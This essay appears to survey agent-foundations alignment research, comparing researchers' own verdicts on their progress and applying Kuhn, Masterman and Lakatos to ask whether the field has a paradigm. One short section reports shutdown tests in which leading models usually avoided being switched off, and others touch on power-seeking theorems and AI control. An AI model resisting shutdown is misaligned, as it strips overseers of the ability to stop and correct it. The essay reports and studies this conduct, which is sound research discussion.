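Wentworth says he aims to clear up the main confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough that researchers can find an AI's concepts and redirect its planning towards a good one. At the end of 2024 he wrote that his results were "far beyond what I-in-2020 would have expected" from himself and one other person. His evidence was the theory of natural latents. He also reported that a model of agents had resolved all his most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. That would be a success by his own standard, but only he can tell whether he is still confused.

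In the same update he put the chance of a good outcome for humanity below 50%. Much of his earlier optimism had come from the hope that alignment would soon become a field with a shared paradigm and then progress faster. He had "largely given up on that hope", and expected he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves.

Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. If they had ten years, for example, the remaining work would take thirty or forty at their existing pace. Wentworth thought this improvement was difficult but plausible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He thought it especially plausible if practical tests started giving them regular feedback, which the unsuccessful image editor had been meant to provide.

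A year later, in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth suggested that natural latents might be the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem, and he called the search for the next one "wide open". He didn't return to the productivity estimate. One commenter thought the progress looked small compared with what Wentworth had said in 2024 about how close he was, but admitted to not having followed the research in detail since that summer.

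Kosoy and Wentworth both report that their work is going well for the effort put in, but are unsure that this will be enough. Soares asked only whether the work would be enough, so he could have accepted their favourable reports and still stopped.

### Demski and Garrabrant

In 2020 MIRI asked some of its researchers to choose highlights from their year. Demski chose four pieces and called one of them, a Dutch book argument against causal decision theory, a "large-ish" result. He judged the other three by the reframing standard, valuing them for a shift in perspective. He conceded that one made only a small technical point and that some people might see another as just an explanation of logical induction. He hadn't yet tied the three together.

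After losing his job, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that confusion about concepts such as human values was still the bottleneck in AI safety. So the main task of deconfusion remained undone six years after MIRI had made it a public aim. Demski took this as a reason to continue, and planned further work on tiling agents and the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

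He was more critical of MIRI's secrecy. He thought secret research was significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how such work would affect the world. The idea at MIRI was that a good enough result would lead to something, but it was never clear to him what. If he is right, secrecy may have been one of the failures of execution that Soares suspected.

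In 2021, Garrabrant gave a narrower assessment of finite factored sets. He wanted to become less confused about time and agency, and he thought the framework clarified time. He presented his ideas about agency as speculation and expected some to produce nothing useful. He also reported a major obstacle, the case of two fair coins, which anyone can check from four probabilities.

### The verdicts side by side

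The most recent verdicts come first.

| Who | When | Declared aim | Verdict | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, with Pathak | October 2026 | Efficient learners with proved guarantees | "A small step" | A regret bound for one kind of bandit, and proofs that similar problems are hard |
| Wentworth | 2025 update | Understand natural abstractions | One major foothold, next one not found | Lists of solved and unsolved problems |
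| Wentworth | End of 2024 | Clear up confusion about agency and abstraction | Better than he expected in 2020, but three to four times too slow | Natural latents, and an editor that didn't work well |
| Kosoy | About the end of 2024 | A mathematical theory of agents | Worst known fault may have a solution, too few researchers | New papers and a short post |
| Demski | August 2024 | Deconfusion, and conditions for trust between agents | Confusion is still the bottleneck | His own judgement |
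| MIRI, on behalf of Soares and Yudkowsky | June 2024 | Understand agency well enough to align AI | Significant results unlikely in time | Rapid progress in AI capabilities |
| Turner | March 2024 | Clarify why AI might seek power | "Misdirected thousands of hours" | Arguments that his theorems don't apply to trained networks |
| Kosoy | April 2023 | A theory that can prove a design aligned | Good progress per hour, most work still ahead | Theorems so far, and no fatal obstacle |
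| Garrabrant | 2021 | Less confusion about time and agency | Time clearer, agency still speculative | A theorem and a case the framework can't handle |
| Soares | December 2020 | New foundations for an AI people can align | "Largely failed" | Slow progress on mostly private research |

### How far to trust them

Researchers who depend on donations have a reason to present their work favourably. Kosoy wrote her 2023 article partly to recruit people and to help entrants for a research prize. In her later appeal, she reported spending about $400,000 in the past year, with money from five sources, including MIRI. MIRI therefore has a stake in infra-Bayesianism, and its praise for the work isn't external validation.

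Reporting poor progress can also help researchers raise money. Demski believes that confusion is the bottleneck. If he is right, that is a reason to fund people who work on it, and he set up a donations page in the same post. MIRI now campaigns to halt AI development, and its case is stronger if alignment research is going badly. But the campaign probably didn't cause its pessimism, because Soares gave his verdict at least two years before MIRI turned to policy.

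The 2020 verdict is also credible because MIRI had something to lose by publishing it. MIRI had received about $6.4 million from donors that year and expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million, but it decided against a formal winter fundraiser and told donors it would make its case when its plans were more solid. However, an organisation with that much support can admit failure more easily than a researcher who has just lost a salary. Turner also had something to lose by publishing his verdict on his own theorems, since he had built much of his reputation on them.

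Even honest reports of progress are hard to compare because the field has no agreed milestones. Kosoy measures progress against hours of work, Wentworth against what he expected in 2020, and Soares against the time he thinks is left. MIRI reported "steady progress" in 2019 and wrote "largely failed" in 2020, but the two descriptions could refer to nearly the same results. Alex Altair concedes that theorists are still working out which mathematical objects to study, so it may be too early to agree on milestones.

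Researchers can still set their own milestones. Kosoy could say when she expects a rigorous toy model of her protocol. Readers could check Wentworth's next update against his 2025 list of unsolved problems, for example by asking whether he can now generate a small region of low-level detail from a high-level description.

MIRI's decision to stop is weak evidence about the theory because it depends heavily on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the 2023 poll, one MIRI researcher expected AGI in 52 years, while most of the others expected it in under ten. Someone who shared that researcher's forecast could accept everything MIRI has reported about its progress and still think the work is worth funding.

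## Whether agent theory must answer to experiment

An experiment might show whether a theory of agents is true, but Alex Altair doesn't find experiments useful at this stage of his research. He explained why in *Agent foundations* in August 2025, and readers argued with him at length in the comments.

### Between mathematics and science

Altair describes mathematics as deriving theorems from axioms, whether or not the theorems describe anything real, and science as observing something and looking for a simple theory that explains it and correctly predicts new observations. He wants to understand something real using almost entirely mathematical methods. He thinks this can work because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on a system's physical material. He spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and being asked what experiments he plans feels to him like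 being asked why he hasn't built a prototype.

Altair's main argument is that theorists lack understanding, not data. Chemists need a lot of data, because matter could have obeyed many different laws and everyday experience doesn't reveal the true ones. In AI, he argues, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They want to know what follows from them, such as what fraction of AI systems will seek power. He accepts that theorists need some experience to start with. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out computability theory without inventing the transistor, but Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his life pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine.

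But an answer can follow from known laws and still be too hard to work out. Developers know a network's learning algorithm and training data exactly, yet they can't deduce from these what a large network will learn, so they have to train it and look.

Altair narrowed his claim in the comments. He explained that he had used "experiments" to mean things like writing code to train a network, not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he wants a theory "that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". After a little over three years he had no theory ready to test, and he thought he might need a few more. This position is easier to defend than his original post, which said that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he studies. That statement is hard to reconcile with wanting testable predictions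 about current systems, because nobody can test a theory on systems that lack what the theory is about. Judging by the comments, Altair and his critics disagree mainly about when testing should begin.

### The case for testing now

In a reply to the post, an anonymous critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures something real, there are a million similar-looking ones that don't, and only evidence can tell them apart. The critic added that people who admire the usefulness of mathematics tend to remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later found an application and never hear about the rest.

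The critic also pointed out that two kinds of test subject already exist. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can question a language model cheaply. If a theory of agents applies to neither, it's unclear why it should apply to the first powerful AI. Nate Soares himself expects such a mind to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. A theorist could reply that the theory describes what such a mind will eventually become, but then the theory doesn't cover the period when developers most need help.

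On the critic's view, theorists do lack some data. People resemble ideal agents only in some ways, and the same is presumably true of AI systems. We can't determine from a theorem about agents how much of a particular network's behaviour it covers, so someone has to study the network to find out.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent theory to string theory, whose subject matter experiments can't reach. Altair answered that he is studying agency in general, not idealised superintelligence. Cole Wyeth offered his own prediction that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's ideal distribution, which favours simple sequences. This has apparently come true, but Wyeth admits that the connection with theory is "very loose". The fractal patterns of belief in trained transformers are a stronger example, though they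 concern prediction rather than the pursuit of goals.

### What the history of science supports

The commenter aysja replied that abstract thinking has produced many of science's basic concepts. The examples included Einstein's thought experiments, Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", Landauer's limit and Turing machines. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded only because scientists later checked them against experiments.

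The critic is largely right about Einstein and Schrödinger. Einstein started from Maxwell's well-tested equations and from failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Schrödinger drew on experiments in which X-rays caused mutations, and X-ray images of DNA later helped confirm his idea. Rolf Landauer is a better example for Altair. In 1961 he argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and physicists didn't confirm this in the laboratory until 2012. But Landauer was applying thermodynamics, which scientists had been testing for a century. Altair can start from computability theory, but that theory covers every program without distinguishing agents from the rest.

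Altair's own examples have a similar weakness. He mentions cosmologists, who can't rerun the Big Bang but have an enormous number of observations. He also says nuclear physicists got their first detonations mostly right, but they had spent years measuring nuclear reactions. Their successors still made a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little.

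Turing's work is the clearest case of success without experiments, but Altair probably misdescribed its purpose. He wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, though he said he wasn't very confident of this. One commenter doubted it, and another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question about provability. The title of Turing's 1936 paper names that problem, which supports the commenters.

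The correction doesn't affect Altair's point that Turing managed without experiments. But it means Turing was trying to solve a mathematical problem, not to prepare for a future technology. His solution turned out to be useful, which makes it the kind of lucky case the critic says we remember too well.

Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise. Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined it in very different ways in the 1930s, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. That agreement was good evidence that they had found the right concept, and it didn't depend on any experiment. Theorists of agents could look for similar agreement, but they don't yet have independent definitions that all pick out the same systems.

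Mateusz Bagiński found the parallel with Turing partly persuasive, but suggested that agency might instead resemble the subjects of complex systems research, where a surprising measurement often comes before the theory. For example, biologists noticed that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power ¾, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Theorists later derived the rule from the way bodies distribute resources. They had no reason to look for that derivation until the pattern was known, and a theorist who avoids looking at real agents may miss similar patterns.

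### Is there a precise theory to find?

This argument is older than Altair's post. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo in September 2018, and adds that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness, which has no simple equation because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and environment. He thought that many people around MIRI treated intelligence like momentum, and he suspected it was more like fitness.

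One of Ngo's opponents imagined early astronomers who wrongly insist that planets move in circles. Their successors find the true law, whereas people who say nature is too complicated for laws find nothing. Ngo replied that planets are an unusually simple case. He argued that people who want to know what makes start-ups succeed learn by trying things, and could waste a long time on elegant equations.

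Abram Demski agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but denied that this counts against studying it. Biologists can't calculate fitness from first principles, yet the theory of evolution explains why living things are as they are. He thinks researchers should want an equivalent theory for agents.

Rohin Shah objected that an imprecise theory is too many steps from a safe system. Engineers build complicated things in layers, he reasoned, and each layer has to be reliable enough that people working on the next can ignore its details. Someone who writes *x* + *y* in a program doesn't have to think about circuits. In his view, an imprecise theory supports conclusions only one step away, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah argued that MIRI's theories are at least two steps from a safe AGI, because they have to change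 machine learning, which then has to produce the AGI. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, two steps would both hold 64% of the time, and five would all hold only 33% of the time.

Another participant objected that good engineering allows for errors, since a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. Demski added that security experts need an argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions, not exact predictions of what attackers will do. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system people build. This seems to me the decisive point for trained networks, and checking such assumptions requires looking at the networks. Shah conceded that his preferred approach looks worse if developers have to get everything right the first time, because they would have less chance to learn from evidence.

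Daniel Dewey, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2017, doubted that even a precise theory would help. Rice and Manheim quote him as observing that AIXI and Solomonoff's theory don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and worrying that such descriptions would be too demanding for any practical system. Dewey put the chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help at about 20% if researchers did little other alignment work, and at about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. He said he would be most likely to change his mind if a complete formal description of reasoning helped someone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a current AI system.

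These objections apply to both arguments that require an exact theory, the ones from precise specification and from prediction. Rice and Manheim found no objection in the literature aimed at only one of them. The deconfusion argument doesn't require an exact theory, but Shah's objection about too many steps applies to it. Even incidental utility, the most modest argument, faces Wei Dai's objection that such research could do net harm by speeding up AI capabilities more than alignment. In 2012 he gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory, though in 2019 he still defended the subject as useful.

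In a 2025 comment on Altair's post, Ngo wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. The anonymous critic had quoted Ngo's earlier view against Altair, and can no longer count on his support. But Ngo's comment includes no argument for the change, so it doesn't affect the strength of his earlier point about start-ups.

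### Agents that now exist

Researchers can study weaker agents even if powerful ones don't exist yet, as Altair assumes. In the shutdown tests that Thorstad discusses, three leading models usually avoided being switched off partway through a series of maths problems.

These systems seem to show at least some of the phenomenon, although Altair could fairly say that they are not the agents he fears, and Thorstad infers that unclear instructions caused much of the behaviour. A theorist could predict which changes to the task or the instructions would make a model resist shutdown, and researchers could test the prediction safely because they can still stop these models whenever they like.

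### Proofs in bulk

Progress in AI also affects the theorem standard. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average selected result took the equivalent of three hours of intensive computing in ChatGPT Pro. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

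Mathematicians have led the argument over what such proofs are worth. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Terence Tao is more hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes a description of Tao's "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that one machine proof, its model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős,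 has already inspired further research.

Agent theory has had more trouble finding definitions that describe real agents than proving theorems. The power-seeking theorems had this problem, and Lean could not have caught it, because Lean only checks that a theorem follows from its definitions. Kosoy and Pathak have already used AI to improve a bound and draft proofs, but they still chose what to prove based on their own agenda. If proofs become much easier to produce, a theorist will be able to explore a hundred definitions of agency with the effort that one used to take. That could reveal unexpected equivalences between definitions, like those that convinced people Turing had defined computation correctly. It will also produce many more elegant models that don't describe any real agent, and theorists will need evidence from real agents to identify them.

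## Whether the programmes share a standard of solution, as Kuhn's account requires

Theorists can use evidence from real agents to sort good theories from bad ones only if they agree on what the evidence has to show. Physicists mostly agree on such things, and Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, tried to explain why. He had spent a year among social scientists and noticed how often they argued about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had better answers to those questions, but decided that they had a stock of past achievements that everyone in the field recognised and used as models for further work. He called these achievements paradigms.

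### How students learn what a solution looks like

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and in a 1969 postscript he introduced "exemplar" for the meaning he thought deepest. An exemplar is a solved problem, such as a swinging pendulum or a ball rolling down a slope, that students work through in laboratories and at the ends of textbook chapters. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but can't do the problems. They know that force equals mass times acceleration, but the formula takes different forms for a falling stone, a pendulum and weights on springs. They usually get unstuck by seeing that the new problem is like one they have already done. Kuhn thought this taught them something about nature that they couldn't learn from the formula alone.

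Researchers extend a field in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on another, however steep. Christiaan Huygens then treated a heavy swinging body as many small pendulums linked together. He reasoned that if the links were cut in mid-swing, the pendulums' centre of gravity would still rise to the height it had fallen from. Daniel Bernoulli applied the idea to water flowing out of a tank, and found the speed of the jet by treating each drop as free to climb as high as its speed would take it. If the hole is a metre below the surface, the water leaves at √(2 × 9.8 × 1), or about 4.4 metres per second. Huygens and Bernoulli could each see that his problem was like the previous one, so neither had to define a good solution in mechanics first.

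A community can therefore agree that a problem is solved without agreeing on why. According to Kuhn, scientists accept that Newton and Einstein permanently solved certain problems, but may disagree about what makes those solutions permanent. They don't even need to use words the same way. An investigator once asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it doesn't give off a molecule's characteristic pattern of light.

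Schools without a shared achievement have no common example of a good solution, so they argue about standards. Before Newton, some writers on optics thought light consisted of particles given off by objects, some that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye sent something out. Each school gave most weight to the observations it could explain best, and its writers wrote partly to answer the other schools. Kuhn thinks such arguments tend to be circular, because each side defends its approach by criteria that come from that approach.

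Researchers can disagree even in a mature science. Physicists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, but Kuhn points out that they apply them differently. Einstein thought the inconsistencies in early quantum theory were intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to remove them. Kuhn thinks this variety is useful, because research would stop if every scientist took up every new theory, and there would be no revolutions if nobody risked taking one up.

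### Who accepts what

The four standards could be values of this kind, which agent theorists share but weigh differently. To find out, we can ask who accepts each of the eight results and by which standard. A dash in the table means that nobody seems to have made a serious claim of success.

| Result | Theorem | Confirmed prediction | Confusion removed | Usable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | The TARK conference, and an outside expert who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy | – | MIRI | – |
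| Infra-Bayesian learning | Reviewers at COLT and a machine learning journal | – | Kosoy | – |
| Power-seeking theorems | Reviewers at NeurIPS; Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof | – | Turner at first, but he changed his mind | – |
| Finite factored sets | Garrabrant, and others who built on the proof | – | Garrabrant, about time more than agency | – |
| Functional decision theory | – | – | Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein; Schwarz and MacAskill disagree | – |
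| Natural latents | Wentworth and Lorell | – | Wentworth and Lorell; at least one reader disagrees | Wentworth and Lorell tried, and say they failed |
| Predictions about trained networks | Richens and colleagues, and Cifuentes, who extended their proof | Shai and colleagues; Jerpelea found a weaker effect | – | – |
| The shutdown problem | Thornley; Thorstad doubts that the theorems show a real danger | Thornley's team, in part | Thornley, who built on the 2015 paper | Cullen and colleagues, on small models; Thorstad doubts the need |

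Seven of the eight results in the table include a theorem, and the camps rarely dispute the proofs. Yet no result is accepted by every camp as progress towards aligned AI, so a correct proof is not enough for agreement. Turner, for example, accepts his own proofs but still thinks he wasted his time on them.

Logical induction comes closest to a result that all the programmes accept as a solution. MIRI's researchers think it cleared up a confusion, and a well-regarded outsider was impressed. But Open Philanthropy was sceptical on balance after hearing from its advisers, and Kosoy objects that the theory sets no useful limit on how long learning takes.

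Yet Kosoy, with Appel, borrowed its imaginary market to prove a regret bound, and Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer adapted the approach to choices. Both groups saw a new problem as like an old one and reused the solution, much as Huygens and Bernoulli did. Appel and Kosoy could do this without sharing MIRI's view of why the original result mattered.

So agent theory probably has at least one exemplar, but only some of its researchers use it. The work on natural latents takes its methods from information theory, and the work on belief geometry takes them from the study of chaotic systems. The small number of researchers isn't a problem for Kuhn's account, because he thought a typical scientific community might have a hundred members and that a revolution could take place in one with fewer than twenty-five.

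### Does disagreement rule out a paradigm?

Agent theorists profess different standards, but this doesn't by itself show that they lack a shared paradigm. Kuhn says that researchers with a shared paradigm are committed to the same standards, but he also says that scientists can recognise the same achievement while disagreeing about what makes it good. Four theorists might give four different reasons for admiring a result and still all use it as a model.

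The table supports a better argument. If the theorists had a paradigm, they would all treat some result as a solved problem worth imitating, even if their reasons differed. Einstein and Bohr disagreed about whether early quantum theory was acceptable, but neither doubted that it predicted the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Agent theorists have no result that they all accept in this way.

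The programmes do share some of the other things that Kuhn thinks a community has in common. His postscript lists formulas and pictures of how things work, as well as values and exemplars. Most of these programmes start from much the same picture, an agent that models the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility, and then change part of it. Logical induction changes what the agent knows about mathematics, infra-Bayesianism changes its probabilities, Thornley's work changes its preferences, and functional decision theory changes how it compares actions. The theorists know which ideal they are trying to fix, but they disagree about which fault matters most and how to tell when someone has fixed it.

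Mature sciences are divided too. Theoretical physicists want elegant laws and experimenters want reliable measurements, but nobody concludes that physics lacks a paradigm. The comparison with agent theory doesn't quite work, though, because experimenters in physics often take their questions from theorists, and both sides accept the answers. Kuhn gives the example of a machine that George Atwood invented almost a century after Newton published his laws of motion. It gave the first clear demonstration of the second law, but measurements made with it would have meant nothing without Newton's theory.

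Some agent theorists use experiments to test theory. Shai and colleagues took the fractal shape of an ideal predictor's beliefs from an existing theory and looked for it in a network. But Kosoy gives experiments on deep learning a low priority, and Altair has no theory ready to test. Neither would have had to change a definition if Shai's team had found no fractal, so their work and the experimenters' work are not yet parts of the same project.

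The four standards might also be stages of a single process. Researchers would first clear up a confusion, then prove something about the clarified concept, then confirm a prediction and finally build a tool. The camps would then disagree only about which stage work must reach to count as a success. The shutdown problem has developed in roughly this order. Soares and colleagues made the difficulty precise in 2015, Thornley proved theorems about it, and his colleagues trained models that partly behaved as he predicted.

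But research doesn't have to follow this order. Kuhn notes that early scientists got many of their less obvious facts from crafts such as metallurgy, whose practitioners had useful methods long before anyone could explain why they worked. Without a timetable, failure is also hard to recognise, because any theorem without an application can be called an early stage. In ten years, logical induction has led mainly to more theorems. That may be normal for deep mathematics, but those who defend it as a first stage should be able to describe the next stage.

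### Several paradigms at once

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who worked in the computer sciences, thought Kuhn was right about ordinary research but unclear about paradigms, a word he used in at least twenty-one ways by her count. Her chapter *The Nature of a Paradigm*, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), distinguishes several meanings that readers had confused. A paradigm can be a general picture of the world or an achievement that a community recognises. Fundamentally, though, Masterman argues that it is an artefact people can use to solve puzzles, and that it can work before anyone has a theory.

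On this view, a field can have several paradigms at once, because it can have several such devices. Agent theory seems to have more than one. The imaginary market has helped to solve problems about belief, choice and regret. Regression onto an ideal observer's beliefs has worked, to different degrees, on several kinds of system, as have rewards for varying the time of shutdown. In Masterman's terms, agent theorists have a common picture and several devices, but no achievement that they all recognise.

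This is a better description of the field than "no paradigm", but Kuhn had partly conceded it. In his original preface he said that each competing school in an immature field has something much like a paradigm, and in the postscript he dropped "much like". By then he thought a field matured by acquiring a particular kind of paradigm, rather than its first one. This kind identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever enough researcher of success.

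By that test, the programmes differ. Kosoy's programme has kept making progress on its own open problems with methods that grew out of her earlier work. Researchers who study belief geometry can choose a new hidden process, calculate the shape they should find and look for it. Both groups seem to be doing something close to what Kuhn called normal science. Wentworth calls his search for the next foothold after natural latents "wide open", so he has an important result but not yet a supply of puzzles he can expect to solve.

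We should be careful about such judgements, because any school makes progress by its own standards. Kuhn remarks that people who say philosophy never advances mean that there are still Aristotelians, not that Aristotelianism has failed to improve. Researchers in Kosoy's programme could solve its problems for decades without making any AI system safer.

A practical field may not need a single paradigm. Car makers and locomotive makers rely on the same physics but learn from different model solutions, and neither has to refute the other. If alignment is many separate engineering problems, a method for shutdown and a method for reading beliefs could develop side by side. That would suit theorists who want one account of agency less well, because they will eventually have to decide whether an agent has one probability distribution or a set of them.

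### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos, who edited the 1970 volume with Alan Musgrave, offered a way to compare programmes that don't share a paradigm. He thought researchers normally protect their central ideas by changing secondary assumptions, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He considered a programme progressive if the changes led to predictions of new facts, some of which turned out to be true, and degenerating if they only accommodated what people already knew. Newton's theory did well by this test. Edmond Halley used the theory to predict, correctly, that a comet would return in about 1758.

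Belief geometry also does well. Shai and colleagues predicted the fractal before they looked for it. Piotrowski and colleagues later made a change to explain a second, unexpected fractal, and it was more than a patch because it also gave the right rate at which old letters lose influence. The shutdown work has had a smaller success of the same kind, since Thornley's prediction that neutrality would carry over to uncertain outcomes partly came true.

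The power-seeking programme did worse. Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that agents are optimal, but nobody used their new theorem to make a new prediction about a trained network and confirm it. Turner abandoned the programme two years later, for reasons that fit Lakatos's account of research programmes.

The test can't be neutral between the four standards, however, because it is one of them. Logical induction and finite factored sets predict no new facts about the world, but their makers never said they would. Lakatos himself didn't expect mathematics to progress by predicting such facts. In *Proofs and Refutations* he described mathematicians improving a theorem and its definitions together as they met counterexamples. Garrabrant's two fair coins are a counterexample of this kind, so a fairer test of finite factored sets would be whether anyone has improved the theory in response.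 Passing that test still wouldn't show that the theory describes any actual AI.

### The argument over "preparadigmatic"

Alignment researchers have their own dispute about Kuhn, much of it over how a paradigm starts. Wentworth advises people in a preparadigmatic field to work hard to explain their frames, meaning the concepts, tools and strategy they bring to a problem. He thinks that in a field without shared frames, these explanations spread ideas and eventually lead to a paradigm.

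Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, considers this misguided. He reads Kuhn as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches already think are important. He therefore thinks researchers should find out which problems rival camps care about and solve them in their own way. He names Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau as examples of people whose camps a result should impress. None of the eight results comes close to passing that test.

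Kuhn's history of electricity supports Kwa. In the early eighteenth century, some electricians were mainly interested in attraction and friction, some treated attraction and repulsion as equally important, and others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. In the 1740s, attempts to bottle the fluid produced the Leyden jar, which could store a charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, and the theory won most people over even though it couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. A trained model that avoids shutdown might play a similar part in alignment, since theorists, experimenters and developers all have reason to want an explanation.

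Newton's case is less favourable to Kwa. Many of his rivals wanted a mechanical explanation of gravity, in terms of particles pushing on one another. Newton couldn't give one, and some rejected his theory for that reason. But scientists found they couldn't do without the theory, and by the middle of the eighteenth century most had accepted gravity as a basic property of matter and stopped asking for the mechanism. Newton solved problems his rivals cared about, but he also changed their minds about which problems needed solving. Something like Wentworth's explaining has to happen too, though Kuhn's examples suggest people listen more readily to someone who has already solved something.

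Wentworth doesn't claim to have a paradigm yet. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recalls a conversation in which he said that he didn't think natural abstraction was a good paradigm but expected it to lead to a better one. Asked how many paradigms away the right one was, he guessed "maybe 3". The post also recalls, less confidently, an argument between Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt about AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be aligned. Greenblatt argued that control would help soon, and Wentworth argued that it wouldn't lead to better paradigms. Greenblatt couldn't remember the exchange but found it plausible.

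It is reasonable to ask whether an approach will produce better successors, but the question is very hard to answer in advance. If Wentworth moved from three paradigms away to two, nobody outside his programme could tell. One commenter on the post suggested separating whether an idea brings an individual closer to understanding something from whether a problem has been solved, which a group can agree on much more easily. The commenter allowed for exceptions. In the 1930s, logicians agreed that the problem was their own confusion about computation, and the Church–Turing thesis removed it for nearly everyone. MIRI's hopes for deconfusion depend on repeating this rare kind of success.

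Others would prefer to drop the word "preparadigmatic". One worry is that outsiders will take it to mean that people sit around being confused for years. Another researcher argued that outsiders would be right to be wary, since a field without settled standards will probably throw away more than 80% of its work. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning fits Kuhn's account of optics, in which Newton drew on all the earlier schools but adopted none of them in full.

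A deeper objection is that Kuhn was writing about people who want to understand nature, whereas alignment researchers want to make something. On this view, alignment researchers already agree on the goal, a powerful AI that is good for people, and disagree only about how to reach it, so they could learn more from engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. Kuhn gives this objection some support. He set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because those fields exist mainly to meet an outside need. He also thought that scientists solve problems quickly in part because they, unlike engineers, can choose ones they expect to be able to solve. Soares stopped work on MIRI's main project because he didn't think alignment researchers were free to choose their problems that way.
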